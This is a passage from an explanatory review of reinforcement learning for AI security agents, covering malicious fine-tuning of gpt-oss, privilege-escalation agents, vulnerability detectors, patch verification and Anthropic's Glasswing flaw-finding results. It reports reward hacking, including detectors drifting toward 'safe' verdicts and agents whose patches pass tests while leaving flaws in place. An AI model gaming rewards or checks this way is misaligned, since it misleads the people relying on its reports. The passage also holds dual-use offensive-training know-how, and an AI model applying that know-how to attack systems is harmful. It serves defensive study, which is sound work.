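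OpenAI ran a larger experiment before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model, so the company wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. It used its most effective training methods to simulate an attacker with expertise in reinforcement learning and a computing budget of millions of dollars. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach *malicious fine-tuning*.

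For the cybersecurity half of the study, the researchers trained gpt-oss to solve 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using a command line and a web browser. They blocked websites that carried solutions and saw no cheating through the browser. The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional challenges it had not seen, but the gain was within the margin of error. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on every test. On five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to attack in a long chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

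Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and tried ways of picking the best of several proposed actions. None of these added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries when searching public source code on a private machine, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on a live system.

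The modest result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but it is weak evidence about what such training can do in general. The training set was small and contained no real zero-days, and the researchers thought they might have fallen short of the model's full potential. OpenAI also considered o3, the model used for comparison, well below its threshold for high cybersecurity risk, and much stronger models have since appeared.

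Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches. It had already had extensive training as an agent, so training on another 264 challenges did little to correct these problems, which is why the gain was small.

Weaker models have more to gain from the same kind of practice, which probably explains part of the improvement in the imitation studies. In Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues trained a small model that other researchers had adapted for software engineering. It solved none of the 323 challenges before training and 16.7% afterward. But the Qwen model it was based on could already solve 10.8%, so the initial zero probably reflected trouble with the unfamiliar tools more than ignorance of security. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning how to take the test.

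### Rewarding administrator access on Linux

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) obtained a much clearer gain from reinforcement learning in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They wanted a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computer, because many organisations can't send sensitive details of their systems to an outside company. Their task was *privilege escalation*. The agent starts with an ordinary user account on a Linux machine and has to gain control of the administrator account by exploiting a weakness in the machine's configuration. The flag is in a file that only the administrator can read.

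The researchers generated practice machines from ten families of known weaknesses, changing the names, passwords and file locations each time. They first trained Qwen3, in a version with 4 billion parameters, to imitate 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Reinforcement learning on newly generated machines followed. The reward was

reward = outcome (+1 or −1) + efficiency bonus (0 to 0.1, for successes only) − penalty for an invalid tool request (0 or 0.05)

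The worst possible success therefore scores 0.95 and the best possible failure scores −1. The bonus can make a fast success score higher than a slow one, but an attempt that fails to gain access always scores lower than one that succeeds, however fast or tidy it is.

The final test used 12 scenarios from an existing benchmark, with ten runs of each and a limit of 20 rounds per run. The success rate rose from 40.8% for the original model to 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run. With a limit of five rounds, the small model succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude in 66.7%.

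Imitation added more percentage points than reinforcement learning, but it also had more room for improvement. Reinforcement learning then cut the number of failed runs from 25 to eight. All eight were in one scenario involving the container software Docker, which tested a type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately kept out of training. The trained model succeeded in two of its ten runs in that scenario, while Gemma 4, a larger model with no special training for the task, succeeded in all ten. The trained model never failed in the other 11 scenarios. The training thus made the model extremely reliable on new examples of familiar weaknesses, but hardly helped it with an unfamiliar one. Because the researchers withheld only one type of weakness, the study can't establish how general this limit is.

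The trained model also depended less on the wording of its instructions. In a separate check, the original model succeeded in 42.1% of runs with detailed instructions and 21.7% with minimal ones. The trained model succeeded in between 88.3% and 91.7% of runs, whichever version it received.

In a side experiment, Normann and colleagues compared a teacher that could see the solution with one that saw only what the student would see. The unaided teacher's student scored 73.2% on practice machines held back from training, while the other teacher's student scored 65.2%. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero relied on hints to record successes on challenges that their teachers could not otherwise solve. The Linux result suggests that hints have a drawback, because a teacher with hints may take steps that a student without them has no way to work out.

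The other experiment added a reward for succeeding in fewer rounds. Agents that received it often began by trying familiar exploits before looking for evidence that the machine was vulnerable to them. By the end of training, they succeeded on 75% of runs on machines held back from training, compared with 83% for agents rewarded only for gaining access. Adding the round bonus to the efficiency bonus also lowered success, from 87% to 79%. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so either difference alone could be chance, but the two together make a real effect more likely. Under every version of the reward, success on the held-back machines eventually fell while success in training stayed high, which suggests that the models were overfitting to the training machines. Normann and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of the model, from step 300 of 1,000.

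They estimate that training the final model cost $121. They say they know of no earlier use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on an interactive security task, but OpenAI's experiment and the cryptographic study both came before theirs. Their clearer contribution is that they carefully separated the training machines from the test machines, which makes it easier to tell what the model learned.

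### Triggering flaws in a general-purpose model's training

Xiaomi used confirmed successes as part of the training for a general-purpose model, MiMo-V2.6. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks, alongside programming, office work and visual design. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so about 63 tasks and 1,000 attempts per step concerned security. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger version, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash.

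Xiaomi chose triggering known flaws as the security task largely because OSS-Fuzz provides tens of thousands of manually confirmed examples, far more than exist for other security tasks. The agent received the source code and a working copy of the program so that it could see what its inputs did. *MiMo-V2.6* calls triggering known flaws a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies writing exploits, escalating privileges and solving capture-the-flag challenges.

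The table compares the two models with their predecessor, MiMo-V2.5 Pro, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored highest on every benchmark where Xiaomi reports a score for it. ExploitBench is the exploitation benchmark from Brumley's team. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench (Xiaomi's own) | Security tasks chosen by Xiaomi | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
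| CyberGym (corrected by Xiaomi) | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex flaw from a bug report | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Advance through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

The new models improved on every security test, including the two that go beyond triggering a flaw. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the security tasks, because MiMo-V2.6 also had far more reinforcement learning in many areas. Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 19.0 to 71.9 over the same period. A model that is much better at understanding and running large programs would probably become better at attacking them even without security training.

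Comparing Flash with Pro is more informative. They are about equally good at triggering flaws, but Pro is much better at exploiting them, scoring almost three times as high on ExploitGym. Codex and Claude show the same pattern in CyberBinGym.

Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment that shows the effect of the security reward more directly. Its engineers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate records from MiMo on tasks of every kind. About 14% of this material, measured by length, concerned security. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on roughly 1,000 tasks that required it to trigger known flaws. On a small version of Xiaomi's own security benchmark, the score rose from 5.7 to 31.3 after imitation and to 47.0 after reinforcement learning. Xiaomi has released the reinforcement learning tasks to the public.

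Training on security tasks alone produced the last gain, of 15.7 points. This is the best evidence in *MiMo-V2.6* that the reward itself works. However, the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Xiaomi reports no exploitation or repair scores for this model. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for triggering flaws makes it better at triggering similar flaws, but not whether it also gets better at triggering different ones, or at exploiting or repairing them.

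The figures also explain why Xiaomi and the Linux researchers both start with imitation. If a model succeeds in 5.7% of its attempts at each task, the formula from Bay and Yearick gives a 39% chance that a group of 16 attempts will contain no success, in which case the model will learn nothing from it. At 31.3%, the chance is about 0.2%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so more groups than this will be useless in practice, but a higher initial success rate is still a clear advantage. *Mastermind* (2026) describes the same sequence for a model that plans how to reproduce a flaw, trained first on records from Claude Code and Codex and then with GRPO.

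Some developers buy their training tasks. Brumley reports that Bugcrowd supplies some partner companies with up to 10,000 reinforcement learning environments a month. That would be about 15 times the number in CTF-Dojo, although the figure is a supplier's claim about its own product. Brumley also describes a process for turning newly discovered zero-days into tasks whose answers no model can have memorised.

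### Defensive aims and defensive tests

Two of the six projects with test results above, CTF-Dojo and CyberFactory, are presented as defensive. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that CTF-Dojo makes powerful security agents easier to train for any purpose. Yang and colleagues named CyberFactory's model OpenAegis, after the shield of Zeus and Athena, to express its defensive purpose, but they warn that the model carries risks and recommend verifying its users' intentions.

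Two more cite defenders' needs. The introduction to Cyber-Zero mentions the need to detect and patch vulnerabilities faster, although the paper also describes its tasks as offensive. Normann and colleagues write that releasing their model supports defensive research, and describe its dual-use risk as real. The remaining two had other aims. OpenAI wanted to estimate misuse, and Xiaomi wanted a better general-purpose model.

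None of the six includes a test of repairing vulnerabilities among its main results. Yang and colleagues trained OpenAegis on patching too, but their main comparison covers only triggering vulnerabilities. Xiaomi tested its models on ordinary programming work, including bug fixes, but all five of its security benchmarks measure triggering or exploiting vulnerabilities.

These tests are still somewhat relevant to defence. A model that can reproduce a flaw would help a maintainer who receives a vague report of it. But a defender also needs to know how often a model raises false alarms, and the Linux study could not measure this because every test machine had a weakness to exploit. A model with a perfect score on such machines might still search a secure one indefinitely, or report a problem that isn't there.

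*CyberForge* (2026) reports repair scores for three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model. Its researchers inserted flaws into software, verified them and trained the models on records from a teacher model. They tested the models on SEC-bench, a set of security tasks in C and C++ programs that resembled the training material, and on PatchEval, which measures the repair of vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, using the stricter of two scoring rules for repairs.

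| Student | SEC-bench, before → after | PatchEval repairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0% → 9.3% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% → 16.7% | 3.9% → 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% → 72.7% | 12.2% → 14.8% |

The two smaller models more than tripled their repair scores. The largest model gained 14.7 points on SEC-bench but only 2.6 on repairs, perhaps because the repair test used different programming languages from the training material. Even after training, that model repaired fewer than one in six of PatchEval's vulnerabilities.

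## Training defenders without an exploit

Trainers can also reward defensive work directly. A model can label code as vulnerable or safe, explain a flaw, cite evidence for it or write a patch. None of these tasks requires the model to trigger a flaw or take control of a machine. If such rewards worked well enough, nobody would need to teach a defender to break software. But these answers are harder to check than a crash or a captured flag.

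### Rewarding the right label

Public records of past vulnerabilities contain thousands of functions in two versions, before and after the patch. A model reads one version, answers "vulnerable" or "safe", and earns the reward if its answer matches the record. For the badge program, the right answer would be "vulnerable" for the version without a length check and "safe" for the version with one. The code doesn't have to run, so trainers can use functions that would be difficult to build and test.

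This reward is weak because a model can earn it by guessing. Suppose a model can properly analyse 20% of functions and picks one of the two labels at random for the rest. It then gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the labels right, and two-thirds of its rewards come from guesses. GRPO reinforces these guesses like any other success, and guessing takes less work than analysis.

For this reason, researchers often count a pair as correct only if the model labels both versions correctly. A model that always answers "vulnerable" gets half the labels right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each function gets 25% of the pairs right.

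In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained VulAgentRL, a 7-billion-parameter detector that can look up other parts of a program before it answers. It got 26.4% of pairs right after imitation training and 27.7% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the label. It called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs. When the researchers also rewarded the model for citing the right evidence and naming the type of flaw, that figure fell to 19.0%, and the share of correct pairs rose to 37.8%.

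A badly designed reward can also push a model towards answering "safe". In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) tried reinforcement learning on a detector they had already trained by imitation. The highest reward required both the right label and the right type of flaw. The model began to miss far more vulnerabilities, and the researchers suspected reward hacking. In *From SFT to RL*, a comparison of training methods, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) found that a reward based on the type of flaw led their model to call nearly everything safe.

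Suppose half the functions are vulnerable, the model cannot tell which, and it can name the right type for one flaw in five. Answering "safe" then earns the reward half the time, while answering "vulnerable" and naming a type earns it one time in ten.

In *From SFT to RL*, even a plain label reward left the model worse than it was after imitation, whereas VulAgentRL improved slightly. The disagreement may come from how the two studies scored their models. Li, Yu and Wang gave credit for a vulnerable function only if the model identified the actual cause of the flaw, and a model can get slightly better at labelling code while its reasoning gets worse.

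Models often label code correctly for the wrong reasons. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,527 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly called a function vulnerable. The paper's figures imply that the model identified the actual cause in about 1,900 of them, just over a third. A maintainer who received the other reports would have to work out the problem from scratch.

### Scoring the explanation

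VULPO is also the name of a training method that scores the explanation as well as the verdict. A second model acts as the judge, with access to the public description of the vulnerability and the patch that fixed it. The reward is

reward = 0.4 × verdict (+1 or −1) + 0.2 × location (0 to 1) + 0.4 × cause (0 to 1)

The last two terms count only if the verdict is right, and a badly formatted answer incurs a small penalty. A correct guess with a worthless explanation therefore scores 0.4, a full analysis scores 1.0 and a wrong verdict scores −0.4. The researchers also gave extra weight to functions that the model usually got wrong and to vulnerable functions, the latter to counter the drift towards "safe" verdicts.

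The table shows how different kinds of training affected one small model, Qwen3-4B. Preference training uses a fixed collection of better and worse answers. The figures come from *VULPO* and *From SFT to RL*, which share most of their researchers and use nearly the same data, so neither independently confirms the other. A pair counts as correct only if the model identifies the actual flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the patched version no longer has it, so random guessing would score far below 25%.

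| Training | Pairs right in one try | Pairs right at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.45% | 22.23% |
| Imitation | 14.95% | 34.62% |
| Imitation, then preference training | 16.94% | 40.30% |
| Reinforcement learning with a label reward (MARCO) | 11.52% | 27.51% |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge and a rubric for each function | 21.08% | 47.01% |
| VULPO | 22.60% | 53.91% |

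The researchers had to reconstruct MARCO, an earlier method, so its score may understate its performance. Even so, judged explanations clearly helped. VULPO tripled the original model's score and matched DeepSeek-V3.1, a model about 150 times larger. But in about two-thirds of the pairs, it failed to identify the flaw in either version.

The choice of judge also matters. *From SFT to RL* compared three candidates on 400 answers that people had checked. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them, usually because the answer named a plausible type of flaw but explained it badly. The researchers trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which made one mistake. To test whether VULPO had merely learned to produce answers that this judge would accept, they rescored its answers with a different model. The share of correct pairs was 22.32%, compared with 22.60% under the original judge. This is reassuring, although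 both judges relied on the same public records, so any errors in those records could affect both scores.

Judges are probably this accurate because they are given the answer. The reward can therefore be used only for vulnerabilities that someone has already found, explained and fixed. On new code, the trained model has to work without an answer.

Showing the teacher the answer also hurt the student's performance. In *From SFT to RL*, students that imitated explanations written with knowledge of the vulnerability reported flaws that were not in the code. Students whose teachers worked without that knowledge got about three times as many pairs right. Normann and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on Linux machines.

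Li, Yu and Wang removed tasks on which the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed before reinforcement learning, and the final score fell from 18.77% to 16.02%. This complicates the usual advice to discard such tasks. A task the model cannot solve at first may become solvable later, so discarding it in advance removes the chance to learn from it.

### Checking the evidence

VulAgentRL avoids using a judge by requiring the model to give evidence in a form that software can compare. Its reward relies on a *code property graph*, a map of a program that numbers each piece of code and records how functions call each other and where data flows. The model can query the map, for example to find every function that calls the one it is examining. Its report must cite the numbers of the pieces of code that support its verdict. For the badge program, it might cite the line that sets aside memory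 for forty letters and the line that copies in the name.

In a sample of 138 vulnerable functions, a Claude model judged that 99 could not be assessed without looking at code elsewhere in the program.

The reward is

reward = 0.6 × label + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × type of flaw

The evidence score measures the overlap between the model's citations and those of a teacher model. If *P* is the share of the model's citations that the teacher also made, and *R* is the share of the teacher's citations that the model found, then

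evidence = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If the teacher cites four pieces of code and the model cites five, with two in common, *P* is 0.4, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.44. Citing half the program would raise *R* but reduce *P* to nearly zero.

A correct guess still earns 0.6, but a correct answer with good evidence now earns more. The evidence score also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt gives the right label. Adding a reward for the type of flaw raised the share of correct pairs only from 27.7% to 28.9%, but adding the evidence score raised it to 37.8%. The model also made fewer queries, averaging 4.3 per function compared with 7.6 after imitation.

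The title *Graph Is the Verifier* overstates what the graph does. The graph establishes whether two citations refer to the same piece of code, but not whether that code proves anything. The reward is exact and repeatable, but it depends on the judgment of the teacher, Claude Opus 4.7, whose citations are the standard. A model that found different but equally good evidence would therefore lose points.

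Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that VulAgentRL beat its teacher, Claude, which got 27.3% of pairs right. In that comparison, however, Claude saw only the function and could not query the graph. The result shows that a small model with the right information can beat a large one without it, but not that the small model would win if both had the same information.

### False alarms in whole projects

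Test sets with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions make a detector look more accurate than it would be on real programs, where most functions are safe. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested VulAgentRL on 16 safe functions for every vulnerable one, it caught 66.7% of the vulnerable functions, but only 11.4% of its alarms were correct. A maintainer would have to dismiss nearly eight false alarms for each real flaw it found. The imitation-trained version did worse, with 6.8% of its alarms correct.

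VulnLLM-R, another model with 7 billion parameters, has had a more realistic test. Nie and colleagues trained it to imitate analyses written by two teacher models, and used labels only to filter those analyses. The teachers analysed each piece of code eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer. When every attempt failed, they wrote general guidance on that type of flaw and asked the teachers to try again, which produced about 30% more usable material. They later trained the model on summaries of these analyses so that it would reason more briefly.

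To analyze whole projects, they put the model in an agent that examines one function at a time. The agent supplies the functions on three routes from the program's entry point to the target function, and the model can request others by name. They tested it on five projects from the AI Cyber Challenge, including the web server Nginx. They compared it with rule-based scanners, *fuzzers* (tools that run a program on many varied inputs), and the commercial models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same agent.

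The three agents found the most vulnerabilities. CodeQL, a widely used rule-based scanner, found two. The fuzzers found relatively few despite running for 24 hours on each entry point, while VulnLLM-R took less than an hour per project. VulnLLM-R found about as many vulnerabilities as the commercial models, apart from some in Nginx, and raised the fewest false alarms of the three agents. Claude flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions examined in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, which is too many to be useful.

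The scoring favoured detectors that raise many alarms. Nie and colleagues counted a vulnerability as found if the detector flagged at least one of the functions that the official patch changed. A detector that flags half a program will often satisfy that rule, even if its reasoning is wrong. The fuzzers, by contrast, had to produce an input that broke the program. The agent also found 15 zero-days in the latest versions of five popular projects, which is better evidence that VulnLLM-R is useful, although that count does not show how many false alarms the agent raised.

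### Two checks for a patch

Repair seems better suited to reinforcement learning, because a machine can run the patched program. A patch needs two checks, since the easiest way to stop an attack is to remove the feature it uses. If someone deleted the name field from the badge program, a long name could no longer crash it, but nobody would get a badge. The checker therefore confirms that the old proof of vulnerability no longer works, then runs the program's ordinary tests to confirm that the program still works.

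*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a thorough way to check a patch. The checker rebuilds the program, runs each known trigger ten times, runs the project's existing tests, and then runs the test the developers wrote for their own fix. Such checks can improve an agent without retraining its model. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), for example, a second model uses the results to revise a repair agent's instructions and tools.

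A patch can pass both checks and leave the flaw in place. Suppose the badge program also reads names from a spreadsheet of registered guests. A patch that limits the length of typed names stops the old crash, and every ordinary badge still prints. But a long name in the spreadsheet still overwrites the same memory. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out more generally that two patches can pass the same checks when only one repairs the cause. This is an example of the limit Dijkstra described, that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain.

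*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference stricter checks make. It tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs. The researchers used fuzzers to find further inputs that triggered each flaw. A patch had to block all of them, pass the project's tests, and produce the same output on harmless inputs as a reference patch that the researchers had checked by hand. The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of rewards that would go to bad patches if a trainer checked only the original trigger.

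| Agent | Blocks the original trigger | Passes every check | False share of trigger-only rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 41% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |

The last three are the leading systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. Across all 11 agents, checking patches against only the original trigger inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The tasks were harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, and agents tend to patch the place where the program crashes. On an older benchmark, Codex changed a function listed in the crash report in 64% of the cases where the developers had fixed the problem elsewhere.

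Many of the bad patches in *PatchBench* changed what the program did. Requiring patches to block additional triggers reduced Codex's success rate from 97.2% to 81.7%, and adding checks on ordinary behaviour reduced it to 59.2%. Similarly, *CodeMechanic* (2026) found by manual review that of 51 patches that stopped the known trigger, 17 broke the program's intended behaviour and only 17 were equivalent to the developers' repair.

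Ordinary tests do not catch all such errors. Shen and colleagues cite a study of patches by Claude Code and by the team behind Atlantis, in which 16% to 38% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found the same weakness in data already used to train a general coding agent. Of 873 recorded attempts, 19.4% had passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the real fix in a case described in the task. Having models write better tests is not an easy fix, because 61.9% of the tests they wrote for this purpose rejected the correct patch.

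People write incomplete patches too. *SoK* (2025), a review of automated repair, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fully remove the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. A model trained to reproduce official patches will learn some of these mistakes.

A more demanding check is to attack each patch again. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) paired a repairing agent with one that tried to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched program. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent succeeded in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first trigger. The repairing agent then had to block the new trigger too. The final patches were tested on triggers that neither agent had seen. They blocked 84.7% of the triggers that the official fix blocked and 62.5% of those it missed, compared with 78.1% and 42.1% for Claude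 Code working in a single pass.

These results weaken the case that training on repair avoids the need for exploits. The model may never have to attack anything, but checking its patches requires at least one input that triggers the vulnerability, and stricter checking requires many. Past vulnerabilities come with recorded triggers, and fuzzers can find more for memory errors, as *PatchBench* shows. For flaws that fuzzers cannot recognise, someone has to build the attacks or train an agent to do it.

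### Scoring patches without running them

Some researchers avoid needing triggers by comparing a patch with the human one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way in *Vul-R2*. A critic model compares each proposed repair with the developers' patch and outputs "yes" or "no". The reward is −2 for a "no" and 1 plus a similarity score from 0 to 1 for a "yes", with a separate reward for format. The repair model is trained first on multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options come from its own earlier attempts, and then on writing repairs unaided.

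With ten tries per vulnerability, Vul-R2 exactly reproduced the human patch for 24.83% of the vulnerabilities in the PrimeVul dataset and 39.13% of those in SVEN. Most of the improvement came from imitating worked examples. Reinforcement learning raised the number of exact repairs on PrimeVul from 97 to 108 out of 435, and added seven on SVEN.

Exact match is an odd measure of repair because it counts a good patch as a failure if the developers wrote theirs differently, and it rewards a model for remembering a published fix. Memorization is a concern, since Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark were nearly identical to the developers' patches. Wen and colleagues also marked the lines that needed changing, so the model did not have to find the flaw. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the model would repair a vulnerability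 in practice.

*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) takes a more sensible approach, rewarding a patch that means the same as the human one even if the text differs. This removes the penalty for a different style, but it still assumes that the human patch is right and that other good patches resemble it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends rewarding similarity in vulnerability repair only when running the code doesn't give a reliable signal.

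### Writing safer code

A model that writes code without vulnerabilities would save defenders the work of finding and fixing them. Training for this also looks like the least dangerous option, since the skill is of little direct use to an attacker. But an empty program has no vulnerabilities, so a trainer has to reward code for being useful as well as safe.

Functional tests can show, within limits, that code does what the user asked, but they often don't show whether it is secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes patches by coding agents that pass all the functional tests but fail to remove a vulnerability or introduce a new one. If a trainer rewards only passing the tests, the reward does not discourage such flaws.

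Safety is harder to reward, because test runs cannot prove it. One option is to base the reward on a detector. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, the system SecCoderX trains a code-writing model with a reward from a learned verifier. This is risky, as the detectors described above show. The model can earn full reward while still writing a type of flaw that the detector misses, and false alarms may teach it to avoid harmless code. A trainer could instead attack each finished program with prepared inputs, but would then need exploits again, at least in the checker.

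Writing safer code also doesn't fix flaws in the billions of copies of existing programs such as curl. For those, training on judged explanations and cited evidence can teach a small model to point a maintainer to suspicious code without teaching it to produce a working trigger. The maintainer still has to separate real flaws from false alarms, and the most reliable way is to run the program and try to make it fail.

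## Agents that confirm a flaw before reporting it

An agent can also do this checking itself and send maintainers only the flaws it has triggered. Confirmation then filters the agent's reports, and the model doesn't have to be trained on the results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run such agents on real software, where nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw.

### From suspicion to report

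*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) outlines how Anthropic used the model to search open-source programs for flaws in the weeks before the model's announcement in April 2026. Anthropic put each program and its source code in a container, an environment cut off from the internet and other systems, so the agent could crash its copy without harming anyone.

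The model first rated each file in the program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins would get a 5. The researchers then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest ratings. Assigning the agents to different files made them less likely to find the same flaw hundreds of times.

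Each agent read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to test them, repeating this as needed. In the badge program, it might test the code that copies in the visitor's name by entering a very long name, which would make the sanitizer stop the run. It finished by reporting either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it. Another copy of the model then reviewed the report and discarded flaws that were real but would affect almost nobody.

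Professional contractors then checked the most serious findings before Anthropic told the maintainers. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, such reports are labeled as AI-discovered and include a suggested patch if the tools have produced one. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public.

Running the program is what distinguishes this procedure from the May 2026 scan of curl, in which Mythos only reread the code.

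The search was fairly cheap. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used media library, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed. These figures don't include the cost of having people check and repair the flaws.

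### How often the reports are right

The filter works very well for memory errors. Anthropic had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser and sent its developers 112 bugs, all of which were real. If the reports were independent, a scanner that was wrong 2.6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 112 right, so the actual error rate is probably below 2.6%. VulAgentRL, which labels code without running it, raised far more false alarms.

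The model was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. In the first results, contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives weaker results for a larger group of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed a high or critical rating for 1,094, or 69% of the real ones.

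Maintainers were stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. The three comparisons use different samples, but the decline has a plausible explanation. A contractor can reproduce a crash without knowing the project well, whereas a maintainer also knows whether users ever run the faulty code and which dangers the project has committed to guard against.

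As of 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) to be real, according to Anthropic's progress dashboard (2026). They had not reviewed another 31,590 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before anyone has sorted through the results. The 94.2% accuracy figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it measures how often a reviewed finding is real but is a poor guide to how often it is useful.

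VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, doubts even that. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, points to 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and 419 that Anthropic has withdrawn. It treats the duplicates as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, but Anthropic's glossary uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. The duplicates are better evidence that agents still converge on the same flaws. Garrity's earlier article supports the argument about delay better, since it identifies 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

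### The backlog of patches

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Four sources show how patching has gone since: Anthropic's May update, that month's dashboard as preserved in a message archived by Openwall (2026), Garrity's record of the early September figures, and the current dashboard.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched, as share of candidates | Patched, as share of reports |
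|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Early September | 26,153 | – | 421 | 1.6% | – |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 1.7% | 12.4% |

Over 164 days, the share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. Some of the unpatched reports may be false alarms, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's review.

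VulnCheck counts far fewer fixed flaws, 217, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 are those of the 629 that are also marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, its list of individual findings. Between September and November, the dashboard's count rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15. Patching has been slow, but not as close to a standstill as VulnCheck describes.

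Outsiders can't verify most of the 629 patches, because the ledger doesn't name a project until the disclosure period for that flaw has ended. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code computed from its description. Once the description is public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed it. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

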